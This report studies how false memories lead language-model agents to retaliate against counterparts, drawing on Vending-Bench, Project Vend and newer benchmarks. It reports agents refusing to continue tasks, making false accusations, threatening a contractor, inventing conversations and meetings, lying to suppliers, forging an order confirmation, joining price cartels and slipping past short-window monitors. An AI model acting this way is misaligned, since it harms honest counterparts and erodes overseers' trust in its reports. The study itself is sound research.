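# False memories of past dealings as a cause of retaliation by language-model agents

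## How an agent remembers a counterpart, and how it can be wrong

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. Some agents deal repeatedly with the same counterpart, such as a supplier, a customer, or another agent in a negotiation. An agent treats its counterpart according to what it believes the counterpart did before, and that belief is sometimes wrong. In this report, a false memory is a wrong belief of this kind that the agent acts on. It can lead the agent to punish a counterpart that did nothing wrong.

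Suppose a café chain leaves its coffee buying to an agent. On 3 March a roaster's sales agent writes that it will deliver 40 kilograms by the 14th, provided the beans clear customs by the 10th. The buyer's agent accepts. Over the next ten days it handles several hundred other messages, and its software condenses older messages to save space, reducing the roaster's offer to "roaster promised 40 kg by 14 March". Customs doesn't release the beans until the 13th. On the 15th the buyer's agent tells the roaster that it has broken a firm promise, cancels the year's contract and demands the deposit back. The roaster's agent replies that delivery depended on customs. The buyer's agent finds no such condition in its memory and accuses the roaster of making excuses.

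Nobody in this story lied, and the roaster broke no promise.

### Where the history sits

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists memory among the tools that developers give an agent, along with a computer interface and a web browser. That description fits how the usual agent works. As *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains, the agent sends text to a language model, carries out the actions the model requests, adds the results to its record and calls the model again. The model receives information about last week's dealings with the roaster only if the agent's software includes text about them in the next call. That text can come from four places.

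The most direct form of memory is the context window, the text a model can take in at one time. It holds a fixed number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words; for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 the limit is 1,000,000. While the whole correspondence fits, the model can read the roaster's exact sentence. Even then, a model's reasoning gets worse as the input grows, as Tirmazi and colleagues note. A bigger window also carries nothing over from one session to the next, which is one reason the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) rejects the idea that large windows make stored memory obsolete.

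An agent can also keep its own notes. Isabella He's *Context engineering* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's tools for developers, describes an agent that writes to files outside its context window and reads them back after a reset or in a later session. The model decides what to write down, so a note about a counterpart is an interpretation of what the counterpart did.

The café's agent went wrong in its running summary. When the history nears the limit of the window, the software has a model condense it and replaces the history with the summary, a step developers call compaction. He's guide calls the result "lossy by design". *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a comparison of compaction methods, describes a summary as a prediction about what the session will need later, and on 5 March the model may well predict that nobody will need a clause about customs. Each later summary builds on the one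 before. The full correspondence often survives in storage, but the agent does not go back to it because doing so is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues give an example in which Claude Fable 5 would need about 26 minutes and $13 to condense 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 afresh, and would have to do this for every question the user asks. The agent can therefore act on an incorrect summary even when a correct record exists. It also cannot find the mistake by rereading the summary because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, the condensed text alone gives no sign of its errors.

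The last kind of memory is a searchable store, a database of short entries. In *Agentic Memory* (2026), the agent can add, update and delete entries, and a search returns the few most similar to the query, three to five in the paper's experiments. The model does not see the others. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) shows how a search can miss a constraint even when the store contains it. Its agents saved the same constraint up to four times in different words, and a search returned only eight entries, so duplicates took the places of other constraints. All eighteen failures occurred in runs whose stores had grown to between 11 and 17 entries.

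### Why reciprocity needs memory

Game theorists study repeated dealings with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Defection is an act that breaks cooperation for one's own gain: the roaster keeps the deposit and ships nothing, say, or the café takes the beans and withholds payment. The standard points are these, with the agent's score first:

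| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other side does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

If the players expect to meet again, each can make the next move depend on the last one. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of this sort, cooperates first and then copies the counterpart's last move. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation collects 5 points and then 0, where steady cooperation would have brought 3 and 3. Let δ be the chance that another round follows. Steady cooperation is then at least as good when 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, which means when δ is two thirds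 or more. (Defecting for good is a weaker temptation; it beats cooperation only when δ is below one half.)

All of this depends on the other player remembering. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* describes the extreme case, in which players remember nothing and can use only unconditional strategies, such as cooperating with a fixed probability. Defecting against such a player does not change how that player acts later. Experiments with people are consistent with this. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, the experimenters controlled how much of the past their subjects could see. Cooperation rose sharply between no memory and the smallest amount of it, and peaked at a memory capacity of two.

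To reciprocate, an agent must both recognise its counterpart and recall what the counterpart did, as Volstorf, Rieskamp and Stevens (2011) note in *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*. They cite an earlier experiment in which people made many errors when tracking only each partner's last move, and a simulation in which errors at that rate sharply reduced cooperation. Recognition alone may even be enough to produce much cooperation. The physicists Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel found high levels of cooperation in a model that required only that a player's willingness to cooperate vary with the opponent (Neuroscience News, *Cooperation Emerges Naturally Through Recognition*), although the player must still tell opponents apart every time.

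Software should remember past dealings more accurately than people, since it can store every move exactly. It loses this advantage when the text that reaches the model is wrong, or when the model misreads correct text.

### Five errors

The first kind of error is *an old observation never updated*. In February the buyer's agent correctly notes that order 112 has not arrived. The coffee comes two days later, but nobody amends the note, and in April the agent refuses to pay a deposit because the supplier "fails to deliver". *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) measured how often outdated facts reach a model, using an artificial store of facts about people and projects. When the store kept every version of a fact, 70.3% of prompts contained a superseded value, usually beside the current one, but none did when each new value replaced the old one under a correct label. The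 70.3% is not an estimate of the everyday rate, because the test deliberately revised four facts in five. A model that sees both values may also pick the right one.

*An invented event* is one that never took place. If the model itself produced the false memory, the term is confabulation. The buyer's agent might recall a call in which the roaster agreed to a 10% discount, and then treat the next full-price invoice as a breach. In Project Vend, a trial in which a Claude model ran a small shop, the model cited a conversation that had never happened. An agent could plausibly form such a memory by mistaking its own earlier text for the counterpart's. While planning, it might write that the roaster will surely accept 10%, and a week later take that sentence for something the roaster wrote. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can tell what they have read from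 what they have produced themselves. In the second experiment, which put their memory under load, models correctly attributed 66% of the items they had read but only 48% of their own. Accuracy on their own items varied from 3% to 90% depending on the condition. The experiment involved no counterparts or promises, so it makes this kind of mistake credible but doesn't show how often agents make it.

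The customs clause is an example of a *lost event*, something that happened or was said but is no longer in the information the agent acts on. Summarisation loss is a lost event caused by condensing a long history. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to sort out email and sets a condition. The summary omits the condition, and when the user tells the agent to carry on, it deletes ten emails without approval. No configuration retained more than 28.6% of the paper's set of naturally occurring conditions from coding work. Those conditions were instructions from the agent's own user, which one would expect a summary to favour over a qualification in a supplier's email.

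An agent can also remember an event correctly but attribute it to the wrong party. If a second roaster with a similar name ships mouldy beans, the agent may complain to the first. Deng and Sinchaisri found that replacing old values did nothing to fix this. Of 223 requests containing an ambiguous name, 145 retrieved a fact about someone else with the same name, although in 94 of those the correct fact ranked first. General-purpose memory systems also handle long conversations among several people poorly, according to *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026), which proposes organising memory by speaker. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* gives a game-theoretic version of the error, in which a player takes part in two games at once, possibly with different partners, and with some probability swaps the two outcomes in memory. The swap changes nothing if both partners cooperated, but if only one did,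 the player credits the defector and blames the cooperator.

The remaining error, *a misreading of a correct record*, is the rarest on present evidence. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which each model received the history of moves before every decision and wrote a short rationale. Before the fifth round of one match, an OpenAI model wrote that both sides had "consistently cooperated", although its opponent had defected in the fourth. The model cooperated again, so the error led to misplaced trust, not retaliation. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe such slips as very rare among nearly 32,000 rationales, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tested a dozen frontier and open models on grid worlds, chess and terminal tasks, found that frontier models made almost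 no errors about what was directly in front of them but still made errors about things they had seen earlier. For current agents, the larger danger is probably what happens to the record before the model reads it.

### When retaliation is unjustified

Retaliation is an act meant to punish or withdraw from a counterpart because of what the agent believes the counterpart did. Dropping a roaster because a rival is cheaper is therefore not retaliation. Retaliation is unjustified when the conduct did not occur, even if the agent is sincere and has good evidence. The café's agent had a written line to support its complaint, but the cancellation was still unjustified. The same test applies to the agent that accused a supplier of theft in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business.

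If the roaster had promised 14 March without conditions and then sold the beans to somebody else, cancelling the contract would have been a response to real defection, though it might have been too harsh. Research on reputation uses "justified" in a related sense, for refusing to help someone who has refused to help others. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* explains that the person who refuses may then earn a bad reputation too. In theory, cooperation is stable only if onlookers approve of such refusals, but Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) found in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* that people judged them neither good nor bad. In the experiments of *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, defection generally lowered a player's reputation by one level, unless the partner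 was bad. If onlookers treat agents the same way, an agent that defects because of a false memory will lose reputation, because everyone else sees it defect against a party in good standing.

The roaster's agent might also defect by accident, if it means to ship the beans but a software fault sends them to the wrong city. Theorists call this an implementation error. *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks* separates it from imperfect memory, in which a player recalls the counterpart's cooperation as defection, or the reverse, with a fixed probability called the recall error rate. Most earlier studies of repeated games assumed this rate to be zero. After an accident, both sides can look at the same record and agree that a defection took place, and the roaster can apologise. If the buyer instead misremembers cooperation as defection and retaliates, the record shows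 that the roaster cooperated, so the roaster has nothing to apologise for and sees the buyer as defecting without cause. If the roaster plays tit-for-tat, it will then defect in response to a defection that really happened.

A deliberate lie about the past can look just like a false memory to an outside observer. A buyer's agent is lying, for example, if it has the customs clause in its context but denies it to recover the deposit. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know what text the model was given and whether its decision followed from the error. Payne and Alloui-Cros reason this way about the misread fifth round. They argue that a model that chose its move from the true history and made up a story afterwards would more likely have defected. The model instead cooperated, as its mistaken account implied it should. This is only one case, and the argument is harder to apply to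 a buyer with a deposit at stake, because an honest mistake and a lie would lead to the same act.

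## A supplier accused of theft: Vending-Bench

In a real dispute between a buyer and a supplier, an outsider can rarely be certain who remembers correctly. A simulation can settle the question because its software tracks every delivery. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses a simulation to test whether a language model can keep a simple business going for months. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. In one run, the agent spent months threatening a supplier over goods that the supplier had in fact sent.

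### A business run by email

The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and it pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders from them by email, sets prices and collects the takings. A second agent does the physical work, such as moving goods from storage into the machine. Orders take a few days to arrive. The agent gets a confirmation email with an expected arrival date, and another email when the goods are in storage.

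The wholesalers are real companies, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes their replies using web information about the company and what the agent asked.

At each step, the agent's model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of the history. The agent has three tools for storing older information: a scratchpad for notes, a store that saves values under labels, and a database searchable by meaning. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,217.93, while the one human who tried the task reached $844.05. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from the same company, sold an average of 23 items per run.

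### Thirty days' notice, then one second

Haiku ordered goods from a vendor called Adrian Everett and paid $272.50. It checked its inventory only once, before the goods arrived. It concluded that Everett had charged its account and sent nothing, and it began to email him every day.

The early emails gave 30 days' notice of legal action. The deadlines shrank from there, and after 77 days of fees Haiku gave Everett one second to pay the following:

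| Demand | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refund for the "undelivered" goods | $272.50 |
| 77 daily fees of $2 | $154.00 |
| Destruction of the business | $30,500.00 |
| Total | $30,926.50 |

The goods account for less than 1% of the total. Everett owed none of it because he had delivered the goods, and Haiku would have had to pay the daily fee anyway.

The same email calls Everett's response "deliberately evasive". The response may well have been unhelpful, but the simulated Everett may have had no way of saying when the goods arrived, since Backlund and Petersson list no delivery record among the things GPT-4o received when it wrote a supplier's reply. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) raise a related objection to Vending-Bench, that a supplier played by a language model can reward an agent for promises no real business would accept. Everett's replies are therefore a poor guide to how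 a real vendor would have answered. But Haiku's mistake, which started the quarrel, did not depend on anything the supplier wrote.

Haiku carried on after the one-second deadline passed. It told the second agent to prepare a small-claims filing, a press release and a social media campaign. In the last published message, the damages stand at $54,520.50 and the dispute covers 124 days. That length fits Haiku's finances. After the purchase it had $227.50, enough to pay the $2 daily fee for 113 days with no other income or spending, and the simulation allows ten unpaid days after that. Haiku apparently ran out of money while it still owned goods it could have sold.

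Haiku made the first of the five errors described earlier by failing to update an old observation. It treated the goods as missing for months after they had arrived, and inferred from this that the supplier had stolen from it.

The dispute would have ended if Haiku had checked its inventory again before the first angry email, or if it had compared the date of the arrival email with the date of the failed check.

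Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of the same period, recovered from a similar mistake in this way, although it took hundreds of messages. It had tried to stock its machine before the goods arrived, and when that failed, it declared at message 245 that the business had failed. Much later it started writing a third-person story about itself, in which the agent rereads an email and notices that the date is later than its attempt to restock. The model worked out that the goods had come, had the second agent load the machine, and made some sales.

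Backlund and Petersson found that this confusion about arrivals was behind most of the failures, in strong and weak models alike. Usually a model read the expected delivery date in the confirmation and assumed on that morning that the goods were already in storage, when they might come later in the day. The second agent then reported an error. A person would have waited a few hours and tried again, but the models looked for someone who could fix the problem. Haiku was unusual in concluding that the supplier was a thief.

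### The $2 fee and the FBI

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average score and also the best-known breakdown. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived. It also treated ten days without sales as the condition for the business failing, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee. As this mistaken deadline approached, it emailed a nonexistent executive team and then announced that it was closing the business.

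The simulation has no way to close a business, so it charged the next $2 fee as usual. Sonnet first reported the fee as an unauthorised charge, then wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the software prompted it to continue its task, it refused on the grounds that the business was dead and the matter now belonged to law enforcement. It claimed that $24 had been stolen. Petersson recalled in Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview with both founders, that the messages grew more extreme when no reply came from the FBI, which Andon Labs had not included in the simulation.

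Haiku was wrong about what its counterpart had done. Sonnet was right that someone was taking $2 a day, but it believed it had already closed its business when it had only announced the closure, so it mistook an ordinary fee for theft. Its belief that someone was charging it without authority was still a false memory.

The remedy here is different, however: Sonnet needed to check whether the business was still open, or whether any of its tools could close a business. Checking the bank balance would have confirmed Sonnet's complaint, because the money really was gone. A memory check that covers only the counterpart's actions would have missed the error.

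### Did the models run out of memory?

The 2025 paper gives evidence against the obvious explanation for all this, that 30,000 tokens is too little and the agents forgot what they needed to know. It compares the average day on which each model stopped selling with the average day on which its 30,000 tokens filled up. Backlund still leaned towards a version of that explanation in the Latent Space interview, where he said that very full context windows had more or less crashed the models.

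| Model | Sales stop (day) | Memory full (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

Haiku's sales stopped an average of 24 days before its memory filled, while the model still had access to everything that had happened since the first day. If full memory had caused the collapse, we would expect sales to have stopped soon after the memory filled.

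Backlund and Petersson also report that the correlation between the two columns is only 0.167. This is weaker evidence against the memory explanation than it seems, because the figure is calculated from nine averages and leaving out one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises it to 0.81. But the higher correlation doesn't establish the memory explanation. A model that sends many messages per simulated day fills its memory and uses up its 2,000 messages in fewer days, so the two columns could rise and fall together even if a full memory did no harm. The order of events in Haiku's case is better evidence than either correlation.

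Backlund and Petersson also tested the effect of memory size directly. They ran GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of memory, and the agents with more memory did worse. Results varied so much between runs that the ranking might be due to chance, but they show no sign that extra memory helps. The agents with less memory also didn't use the three storage tools more. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never read any of them back.

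Forgetting could still have contributed later. By day 77 the original inventory check had probably dropped out of the last 30,000 tokens, and Haiku's daily accusations had taken its place. Haiku would then have been reading its own repeated claims that Everett had stolen from it. One of the Latent Space hosts made a similar suggestion about Sonnet, which kept trying to quit and kept seeing the same charge. Nobody has tested the idea on these runs. If it is right, limited memory helped preserve the false belief, though it didn't create it, by removing the one observation whose date would have shown the belief was false.

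### Newer models

All the models in that paper are long out of date. Andon Labs has since released Vending-Bench 2. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the scores, describes it as a full simulated year with late or failed deliveries, customers who demand refunds, and suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. Backlund, who has seen far more of the logs than anyone outside the company, said in the Latent Space interview that models now "survive the full year all the time", and he agreed that breakdowns like Sonnet's have become less of a problem. But the main score is the bank balance at the end of the year, and an agent could survive the year and still accuse an honest supplier.

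Andon Labs' publications about recent models describe lies, not mistakes. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids and breaking agreements with rival agents. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no such deception by Claude Opus 4.8, although that model still joined price cartels. Because Claude Opus 5 really did break agreements with its rivals, their retaliation against it could have been justified.

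Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent parallel to Haiku's situation in *AutoVend*. They gave five newer models, among them Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, a network of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. On day 170 of one run, an agent using the Chinese model Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites with products the warehouse was short of, and the simulator rejected all 49 requests. An order was on its way, and the agent ended the day and waited for it, which is what Haiku should have done.

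AutoVend's design accounts for at least some of this. Its agents get a daily report that lists goods in transit, expected arrivals and delayed orders, so Kimi K3 did not have to remember to check on them. The simulation also gives agents no supplier to write to, so they can't accuse one. Newer models do still act on false beliefs about their stock. In another run, GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests for more units than the warehouse held, corrected itself, and repeated the same four requests five days later. Shi and colleagues propose testing whether an explicit check of the current state would help.

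Chen and colleagues give their agent more records. It runs a software startup for 500 days and can query 19 database tables about the company, while its customers follow fixed rules. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with, and none of the models beat a simple rule-based program. Good records don't make an agent a good manager, and final cash doesn't measure whether they make it a fairer one.

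### When some suppliers do cheat

In the original Vending-Bench, no supplier set out to cheat, and an accusation of theft against one was false. If some suppliers are dishonest, the same accusation might be correct. An inventory check can still clear a supplier whose goods have arrived, but if the goods are missing, it can't show whether the supplier stole the money or the delivery was lost.

The best evidence on how agents cope comes from *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), in which 18 models each ran an online shop for a simulated year, five times. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 cheat. Some use sham discounts, membership fees or false urgency to inflate the price. Others agree to a normal price and then deliver only 60% to 70% of the goods, or send defective ones. The software deletes the oldest messages as the context window fills up, but it doesn't delete the 20 notes the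 agent can keep.

The agents' main failing, the opposite of Haiku's, was that they kept buying from suppliers who had cheated them. Of 1,141 deals with dishonest suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and product that the agent dealt with at least twice. For 17 of the 18 models, dishonest suppliers accounted for a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most careful, spending 0.12% of its order money with dishonest suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which earned the most, spent 18.48%. Few agents used their notes much, and notes accounted for 2.1% of all tool calls.

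Part of the reason is that the simulation makes blame hard to assign. It pools stock of the same product from different suppliers, so when customers return faulty goods, the return rate doesn't show who supplied them. An agent that wants to punish the supplier responsible has to guess, and can easily pick the wrong one. It can avoid that error by punishing nobody, but then it keeps paying dishonest suppliers.

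We don't know how often the agents guessed wrong. Fan and colleagues rank models on fraud by the share of spending that goes to cheats, a measure that doesn't penalize an agent for dropping an honest supplier on a false suspicion and may even make it look more careful. So there is good evidence that newer models rarely collapse as Haiku did, but almost none on whether they still make less dramatic false accusations. The simulator labels 424 of its suppliers as honest, so a researcher could find out by counting how many of them each agent accuses or abandons over something they did not do.

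## An invented conversation: Project Vend

In spring 2025, Andon Labs worked with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to move its simulated vending business into a real office lunchroom. For about a month, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop for Anthropic's staff in San Francisco. The shop lost money, and the agent tried to stop dealing with Andon Labs after citing a conversation that never took place.

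### A fridge, an iPad and a set of notes

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and took requests from employees on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It couldn't physically restock the shop itself. According to its instructions, "the kind humans at Andon Labs" would do that for an hourly fee and answer questions for free.

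The full history of the shop would have overflowed the model's context window, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes, for example on its balance and expected cash flow, and rereading them later. Backlund and Petersson told Latent Space that the first version of the software took about three days, because they reused almost all the Vending-Bench code and replaced only the simulated parts.

Anthropic says learning and memory were "substantial challenges". One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when staff were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It may have lost track of the decision or just given in to the next person who asked. For a while it also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up.

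### From 31 March to 1 April

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius cited a conversation about restocking plans with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. Nobody called Sarah worked there, and the conversation had not happened.

When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius responded angrily and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". As the argument went on overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign the original contract in person. It then began to write as though it were human.

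In the morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry a package, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a transcript of Anthropic's video about the project, adds that people told Claudius it hadn't turned up. Claudius replied that it had been there and they had missed it.

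Petersson gave the fullest account of the ending in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview from August 2025. An employee who found the messages uncomfortable asked whether this was an April Fools' joke. It wasn't, but Claudius then described in its notes a long meeting with Anthropic's security team that had also never happened. According to the notes, it learned there that somebody had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke for 1 April. Claudius gave this explanation to its customers, apologised and went back to running the shop. By Petersson's count, it had behaved strangely for more than 36 hours.

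The quarrel began with one confabulation and ended with another, a meeting that never took place but was now in Claudius's notes. The second confabulation also included a false accusation that someone at Anthropic had tampered with the agent, though Claudius didn't act on it.

### Why the correction failed

In Anthropic's account, Claudius threatened to replace the firm after someone in a position to know had told it the truth. The correction did not remove the false memory at first and may have made the dispute worse.

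If an agent treats the talk with Sarah as a fact, it will conclude that an employee who denies Sarah exists is either badly informed or dishonest, and either would be a reason to look for another firm. The café's agent made the same mistake when it took the roaster's true statement about customs for an excuse. Anthropic does not report any wrongdoing by Andon Labs in the invented conversation. A false memory can apparently lead to retaliation even if it contains no accusation, because people who truthfully contradict it seem dishonest to the agent.

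Claudius still had reason not to believe everything Andon Labs told it. Anthropic's employees had been trying to trick the agent from the beginning, and an agent that gave up a memory whenever somebody on Slack denied it would be very easy to rob. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, describes several attempts to fool or manipulate the agent at each site on most days. At a time when the agents could see only the display names of Slack users, someone copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a human checked purchases.

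Claudius was not stubborn in general. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that it usually resisted tricks that came in one or two messages but always gave in when someone built up a story over ten or more. A long false story could therefore persuade it even if a short true correction did not.

Claudius needed evidence that didn't depend on either side's word, such as the message records, which would have shown nothing from Sarah. The trip to Evergreen Terrace was even easier to rule out, because Claudius's instructions described it as a digital agent and none of its tools allowed it to travel.

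### The New Yorker's version

Gideon Lewis-Kraus tells the story without Sarah in *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article from February 2026. After customers complained about unfulfilled orders, Claudius emailed Andon Labs' management to report the "unprofessional language and tone" of an employee who was supposed to be helping, and threatened to "consider alternate service providers". It said it had also phoned the main office to complain. Backlund replied that Claudius had hallucinated the call and that Andon Labs had no main office. Claudius then said it remembered appearing in person at the company's headquarters, at 742 Evergreen Terrace.

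The two accounts almost certainly describe the same episode. Both include the threat and the cartoon address, and Petersson said on the podcast that the complaint about tone, the address, the promised delivery and the invented meeting were all part of one sequence.

The accounts differ on what Claudius was complaining about. Backlund said on the podcast that his very short messages prompted the complaint, while in Anthropic's video the complaint is that Andon Labs was replying too slowly. Faulty human memory may explain part of the difference. Petersson remembered a blue shirt where the original message had a blazer, and a year later he told Latent Space that the model was Sonnet 3.5. The message log would settle these points, but the published accounts quote only a few lines of it.

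The accounts also differ on when the threat came. Lewis-Kraus puts it before Backlund's correction about the phone call, while Anthropic puts it after the correction about Sarah. Both can be right if Andon Labs corrected Claudius more than once. In both versions, Claudius responded to correction by inventing something else.

The complaint was at least partly fair, since Backlund admits that his messages were brief. Claudius wrote formal business emails, and Backlund answered the way people do on Slack. The experiment had misled Claudius, because its instructions described the channel as email when the messages actually went through Slack. A one-line reply in lower case is normal in a chat but a little rude in an email from a contractor, so this mistaken idea of the medium may have made Backlund's replies look unprofessional.

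The invented contract made the complaint more serious. According to Petersson, Claudius told Backlund that he had violated their agreement, and recalled going to the company's headquarters to sign it. No such signing took place. The short messages were real, but the false memory led Claudius to treat them as a breach of the agreement. To the extent that Claudius wanted to leave because of this supposed breach, its retaliation was unjustified.

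It was also unsuccessful, and Andon Labs went on stocking the shop. Backlund says the agent tried "a couple of times" to get the company fired and looked for other suppliers, so it may have done more than threaten. But its email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs was secretly acting as the wholesalers too. An agent with a working email account could have cancelled a contract that night. We can't tell from this case whether Claudius would have replaced Andon Labs if another supplier had offered to take over.

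### What Anthropic does not understand

Anthropic says it is "not entirely clear" why the episode happened or how Claudius recovered. It acknowledges that parts of the setup were "somewhat deceptive" and that Claudius had discovered some of them, but it doesn't claim that they triggered the episode. It treats the episode as an example of models' unpredictability over long contexts and declines to predict the behaviour of future agents from one case. That caution is sensible, particularly now that newer models have replaced Sonnet 3.7.

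Anthropic is more confident about what caused the shop's everyday mistakes, many of which it attributes to poor prompts and tools. It suggested giving the agent software to keep track of customers, and *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the agent later received it.

Anthropic says that no part of the episode was a joke, and the trouble began on the afternoon of 31 March, before April Fools' Day in San Francisco. The timing doesn't rule out a prank prompted by the date, because 1 April begins at 5 p.m. San Francisco time on a clock set to universal time, and none of the accounts specifies which clock the agent used. But a prank would not easily explain why the agent spent the night arguing about a restocking contract.

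Petersson's account better explains how the problem spread. Claudius was talking to Backlund and to its customers at the same time. It first wrote as if it were human in the argument with Backlund, then did the same in its other conversations, telling people who asked about their orders that a man in a tie would bring them. If one agent handles every relationship, a false memory about one counterpart can affect how it treats all of them.

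Petersson, who said he was no expert, guessed that Claudius recovered because the invented meeting happened to be the right text to cancel out the effect of everything already in its context. This is plausible, since the meeting in its notes gave Claudius a story in which its strange claims had an innocent cause and were over, so it no longer had to defend them. Nobody has tested the guess, and it would be a poor basis for a repair method because it would mean replacing one false memory with a more convenient one.

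Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) offers a theory that may help to explain what Claudius invented. It mentions Claudius's promise to deliver snacks while wearing a blazer as an example of an AI assistant describing itself as human. The full post compares a language model to an author who can write many characters, of which the assistant is one. Claudius's instructions had cast it as a business owner with a name, email address and home office, and human business owners do ring their contractors and sign contracts at their offices. But the same instructions said that it was a digital agent, and the theory doesn't explain why Claudius contradicted this on 31 March and not in the weeks before.

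Anthropic was also struck by how quickly Claudius became suspicious of Andon Labs. It compares this with its alignment researchers' findings that models can be too righteous and over-eager in ways that might put legitimate businesses at risk. It also worries that agents built on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons at the same time. A supplier that deals with fifty such agents might lose many customers over things it never did.

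### Forgetting, inventing and lying

Andon Labs wrote in its August 2025 safety report that deception "can be hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness". Its agents sometimes gave customers false information about special orders. On the podcast, Backlund gave the example of an agent that says an order is on its way before it has contacted the supplier. Andon Labs says such statements can be innocent, because the correct information may no longer fit in the context window or the agent may fail to use a tool that would have checked the claim. The agents usually apologised and corrected themselves when challenged, so Claudius's reaction on 31 March was unusual even among Andon Labs' own agents.

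Other cases look much more like lying. An agent running on GPT-5 said it had a script that filled Amazon shopping carts. When Backlund questioned this, it gave him the script's name and a list of its inputs, and it didn't admit making the script up even after he raised the possibility of shutting it down. Another agent, running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, was asked for a safety inspection report that didn't exist. It wrote "we don't have the file" in its reasoning, then sent a link to the supposed report, with a summary and an inspection date. That can't be a false memory, because the model had just written that it didn't have the file.

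No such reasoning is public for the Sarah conversation, so the evidence there is indirect. Nearly all the deception that Andon Labs found was making something up to please a customer, and it's hard to see which customer inventing Sarah would have pleased. A liar would also be unlikely to promise a personal appearance that anyone could check by walking over to the fridge. On balance, Claudius seems to have begun with a confabulation, though its later claim that the customers had missed it sounds more like an excuse.

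Backlund described a pattern in which the agent makes up a story and then looks for a way out of it. On another occasion it mentioned a friend it had met at an international snack conference. When employees asked it to invite the friend to speak at the office, it replied that it had only chatted with the friend briefly and wouldn't feel comfortable asking.

The distinction makes little difference to a counterpart who has just lost a contract, but it matters to whoever has to fix the agent. Better records can help an agent that has lost the facts, but they won't stop one that has the facts and still writes something else. Such an agent may even corrupt the records. When Andon Labs asked for proof of one order, the agent emailed itself a fake confirmation and forwarded it.

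Monitoring has a similar weakness. To save money, Andon Labs' automated monitors read only short stretches of an agent's messages, and often can't determine whether a statement is true. A remark about a chat with Sarah from the restocking firm would look ordinary in such a stretch. Andon Labs therefore also has a reasoning model review the history later in much larger pieces, but by then the agent may already have acted.

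### When the language escalates

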